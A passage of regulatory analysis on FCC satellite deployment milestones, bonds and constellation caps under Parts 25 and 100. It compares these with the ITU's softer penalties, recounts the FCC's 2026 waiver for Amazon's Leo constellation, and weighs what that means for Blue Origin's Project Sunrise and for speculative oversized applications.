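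Under Part 100, a company outside a processing round posts no bond. It loses its license if it has nothing working in orbit after seven years, and the FCC caps the constellation if the company misses its nine-, twelve- or fourteen-year deadline. The rule's text mentions the cap only for the nine- and twelve-year deadlines, but the FCC said when adopting the rule that the cap also applies at fourteen years.

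| | Part 25 | Part 100, outside a round | Part 100, in a round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bond | $1 million, rising to $5 million | none | $10 million, falling to zero at 90% deployed |
| Nothing in orbit at the first deadline | license ends, bond lost | license ends | license ends, bond lost |
| Too few at an intermediate deadline | cap, bond lost | cap | lower priority, no cap |
| Too few at the last deadline | cap | cap | cap, and bond lost if under 90% deployed |

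One working satellite is enough to prevent total loss of the license. Under Part 100, even a satellite launched too late to finish its required 90 days of operation would probably be enough.

A company in a processing round that has launched fewer than half of its satellites after six years now keeps permission for all of them but moves to a later round, with lower priority. The FCC calls this approach "build-friendly", reasoning that a company may stop spending money if a cap would leave it with too few satellites to run a useful service. The same could happen to a data-center constellation, but the FCC kept the cap for systems outside a round. Blue Origin could therefore lose more by missing its halfway deadline than a company in a round would, though it would have twelve years instead of six to launch half of its satellites.

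A company whose constellation has been capped may launch only "technically identical" replacements. That could be awkward for a data center, whose owner would want newer processors every few years. The FCC might apply the phrase only to the radio equipment and the orbit, letting Blue Origin change the computers, but the company could not count on that.

Blue Origin could also apply again for the satellites it had lost. A company with priority would lose it by reapplying, but Blue Origin has none. It would need a new approval, and under Part 100 a second license for the same system keeps the first one's deadlines, so Blue Origin would have to persuade the FCC that the new satellites formed a separate system, or get a waiver. The FCC also denies its usual presumption of approval to applicants with a record of noncompliance, and it might hold the missed deadline against the company.

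### The ITU's softer penalty

The ITU, whose timetable the FCC borrowed, cuts less from constellations that fall short than the FCC does. At nine years it limits a system to ten times the number of satellites deployed, and at twelve years to twice that number. It doesn't limit a system to the number in orbit until fourteen years.

The table applies both penalties to Project Sunrise. Each row is a separate example and assumes that Blue Origin had met every earlier deadline.

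| Deadline | Satellites required | Satellites in orbit | FCC limit | ITU limit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Nine years | 5,160 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Nine years | 5,160 | 5,159 | 5,159 | 51,590 |
| Twelve years | 25,800 | 21,000 | 21,000 | 42,000 |
| Fourteen years | 51,600 | 27,700 | 27,700 | 27,700 |

A company that misses the nine-year deadline by one satellite would lose ten satellites under the ITU's rule and more than 46,000 under the FCC's. Amazon Leo asked the FCC to adopt the ITU's penalties along with its timetable. The FCC refused, saying that its own rule was clear and predictable and tied the loss directly to the number deployed. Operators are also still subject to the ITU's penalties, but the ITU's higher limit would not help a company already held to a lower limit by the FCC.

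Such a steep penalty gives a company good reason to launch whatever it can before the deadline. If Blue Origin had 4,500 satellites in orbit near the end of year nine, launching another 660 would preserve its right to deploy the remaining 46,440. Those 660 could be small, as long as they matched a licensed design, because the FCC counts satellites, not their computing power.

Blue Origin might also avoid the cap by requesting a smaller license before the nine-year deadline. If it had 2,000 satellites in orbit, it could ask for a reduction to 20,000. It would then have exactly the required 10%, and would end up with the same limit as under the ITU's rule. The FCC has recalculated a milestone this way before. When it reduced Amazon's license from 3,236 satellites to 3,232, the number due at the halfway deadline fell from 1,618 to 1,616. But that was a cut of only four satellites, and the FCC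 might not approve a cut of 31,600 whose main purpose was to escape a penalty.

### How Amazon avoided a cap

Amazon's broadband constellation shows how the FCC handled a large shortfall under Part 25. The agency licensed the system in July 2020 and required Amazon to have half of its 3,232 satellites in orbit by 30 July 2026 and the rest by 30 July 2029. On 30 January 2026, with 180 satellites in orbit, Amazon asked for two more years to reach the halfway point or, failing that, a waiver. According to the FCC's *Kuiper Systems LLC Application for Extension or Waiver of the Milestone Deadline* (2026), Amazon expected to have about 700 in orbit by the July 2026 deadline.

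Amazon fell far short of the number of satellites it needed in July. TechSpot's *Amazon just got a reprieve* (2026) reports 331 in June, and Aviation Week's *Amazon Leo Ready For Initial Service After Final Atlas V Deployment* (2026) reports that an Atlas V rocket added 29 by early July. In early December, Amazon still had only a little over 400, about a quarter of the July requirement.

Amazon blamed a shortage of rockets. It said launch companies had run late and that weather, technical faults and priority for government missions had caused further delays. Late launches had also held up its prototypes, which it needed to test before settling the design for mass production. In response, it had switched some launches to other companies, paid millions of dollars above contract prices to speed up deployment and invested hundreds of millions in launch facilities. Its factory could make 30 satellites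 a week, enough to build half the constellation in about 54 weeks, which supports its claim that rockets were the main constraint.

SpaceX opposed the request. It wanted the FCC to move the unlaunched satellites into a new processing round, which would lower their priority but not stop Amazon from launching them. SpaceX argued that companies from an earlier round had planned on the FCC enforcing its deadlines. If Amazon could exceed the cap, those companies would face more satellites and more interference than they had expected. The FCC disagreed because Amazon was not changing its frequencies or the layout of its constellation. It also reasoned that other operators should have expected all 3,232 satellites, given how much Amazon had already built.

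On 5 June the FCC's Space Bureau waived the cap for the July deadline. It also waived a rule that would have prevented Amazon from meeting the final deadline after missing the halfway one. It did not grant the two-year extension, which would have put the halfway deadline one year before the final one and required two reviews in quick succession.

In exchange, Amazon's satellites launched after 30 July lost their priority. They regain it on 30 March 2028, or earlier if Amazon reaches half its constellation. Amazon can bring the date forward to 30 October 2027 by certifying that it has built enough satellites to reach the halfway mark and bought the launches for them. Until then, as The Next Web explains, Amazon must ensure that its newer satellites do not interfere with rival constellations, including Starlink.

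Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Grants Amazon Leo Deadline Waiver* reports that Amazon must certify agreements with other operators before using new satellites, and that it "didn't appear to mind the condition". Amazon's reaction is easy to understand, because the condition is milder than the article suggests. The FCC also allowed Amazon to operate without agreements if it causes no interference.

Amazon did not ask the FCC to waive the surety bond, and the FCC did not waive it. Missing the July deadline therefore made Amazon liable for about $5 million, a tiny fraction of the more than $10 billion it had invested in the system.

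The July 2029 deadline is a much bigger problem. Amazon needs about 2,800 more satellites in orbit by then, or nearly 90 a month, but it has averaged about 22 a month since January. If it falls short, the FCC will cap the constellation at the number operating on that date. The New Glenn launches that Amazon ordered in December will not help, because they are for its next generation of satellites.

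### Whether Blue Origin could expect the same

The Amazon decision helps Blue Origin because the FCC accepted that a shortage of launches can excuse a missed deadline, since it does not suggest that a company is hoarding spectrum. The agency once prided itself on enforcing these deadlines strictly, so even one large exception is useful to the next company that falls behind.

But Amazon was waiting for other companies' rockets, while Blue Origin would mostly be waiting for its own. To get an extension, a company must show either that unforeseeable events beyond its control caused the delay or that unique and overriding public-interest reasons justify one. An explosion that began with a faulty valve in Blue Origin's own engine is a weak example of an unforeseeable event beyond its control. A crowded launch range would be a better one. The FCC also expects companies to look for alternatives,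 as Amazon did when it changed launch providers, so Blue Origin might have to show that it had tried to buy launches from other companies.

Amazon could also point to a finished design, a working factory and about a tenth of its constellation in orbit by the time the FCC ruled. A tenth of Project Sunrise would be 5,160 satellites. The FCC put particular weight on giving Americans a second provider of low-orbit satellite broadband, which Project Sunrise would not do. Blue Origin could argue instead that it would give SpaceX's Starmind a competitor, but that argument would be weaker if other companies were also running data centers in orbit.

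The temporary loss of priority would barely affect Blue Origin, which has offered to operate without any. The company would gladly accept that condition, but the FCC would gain little by imposing it. The Bureau justified Amazon's waiver partly by saying that the conditions would push Amazon to launch quickly. To put similar pressure on Blue Origin, the FCC would need a different condition, such as a bond or a series of shorter deadlines.

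The waiver also does not bind the FCC in future cases. The Bureau decided it under Part 25 and said its decision did not prejudge requests under later rules. In July, Amazon asked the FCC to specify which delays would justify an extension under Part 100, mentioning launch shortages. The FCC declined because it had not sought public comment on the question. Blue Origin could ask for leniency if New Glenn ran late, but it would be unwise to base its schedule on receiving it.

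### Do long deadlines reward inflated numbers?

The FCC accepted Viasat's warning about oversized applications only in part. It kept the shorter deadlines for systems in a processing round, where SpaceX had also warned that longer deadlines would attract speculative applications. For systems outside a round, it relied on their lack of priority and on annual fees to limit the problem.

The shorter deadlines were still in force in early 2026, when SpaceX applied for a million satellites and Blue Origin for 51,600, so they did not keep the numbers down. But both companies asked for exemptions, and the FCC had already proposed longer deadlines in October 2025, so the applications do not settle whether deadlines limit how many satellites companies request.

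An ITU list from May 2025 gives Viasat some support. It includes filings for constellations of 1,584 and 882 satellites beside what appear to be counts of one or two in orbit. All had met the seven-year deadline, which requires only one satellite. The counts may exaggerate the problem, because a company can file for the same satellites under more than one name, and SpaceX did launch a group of 1,584 Starlink satellites.

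Viasat doesn't account for how the FCC's cap penalizes a company for requesting too many satellites. In the middle scenario, Blue Origin has about 21,000 satellites in orbit after twelve years and could have 27,700 after fourteen. With a license for 51,600, it would miss the halfway deadline and have to stop at 21,000. With a license for 40,000, it would need only 20,000 after twelve years, so it could keep launching and finish with 27,700, which is 6,700 more than under the larger license.

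That should discourage a company that expects to launch thousands of satellites and can predict its own pace, but it does little to discourage one that only wants the option to launch them later. Such a company could hold a license for 51,600 satellites for nine years after launching just one.

The FCC's claim that systems without priority block nobody is strong for radio spectrum. Under Part 100, a constellation licensed outside a round must be compatible with existing users and must not "materially constrain" future ones. The claim is weaker for orbits, because other operators may plan around satellites that never arrive. The FCC itself requires a company moving a geostationary satellite to avoid positions that other satellites are likely to occupy, including some satellites that are licensed but not yet in orbit. Low orbits have no such fixed positions, so the burden on other operators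 there is harder to measure.

The argument that application and annual fees deter speculation is less convincing. The FCC cited Blue Origin, among other companies, for this view. A fee charged per license gives a company a reason to surrender a license it isn't using, but no reason to request 20,000 satellites instead of 51,600, unless the fee rises with the number of satellites. In its reply to Viasat, the FCC did not say how large the fees are or whether they rise in this way. Even $10 million a year, a figure chosen only for illustration, would total $140 million over fourteen years. That is less than 0.2% of the $78 billion to $126 billion that launching Project Sunrise would cost at New Glenn's reported prices.

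The FCC had considered a stronger deterrent. In October 2025 it proposed requiring a bond, based on constellation size, for every constellation of 200 or more satellites, whether or not it was in a processing round. Amazon Leo calculated that a system of 15,000 satellites would have to post $135 million. At the same rate, Blue Origin would have had to post about $464 million for Project Sunrise, and could have reduced the bond by $9,000 for each satellite it left out of its application. The FCC instead chose a flat $10 million bond, only for systems in a round, because it did not want the bond to influence how large a constellation a company decides to build.
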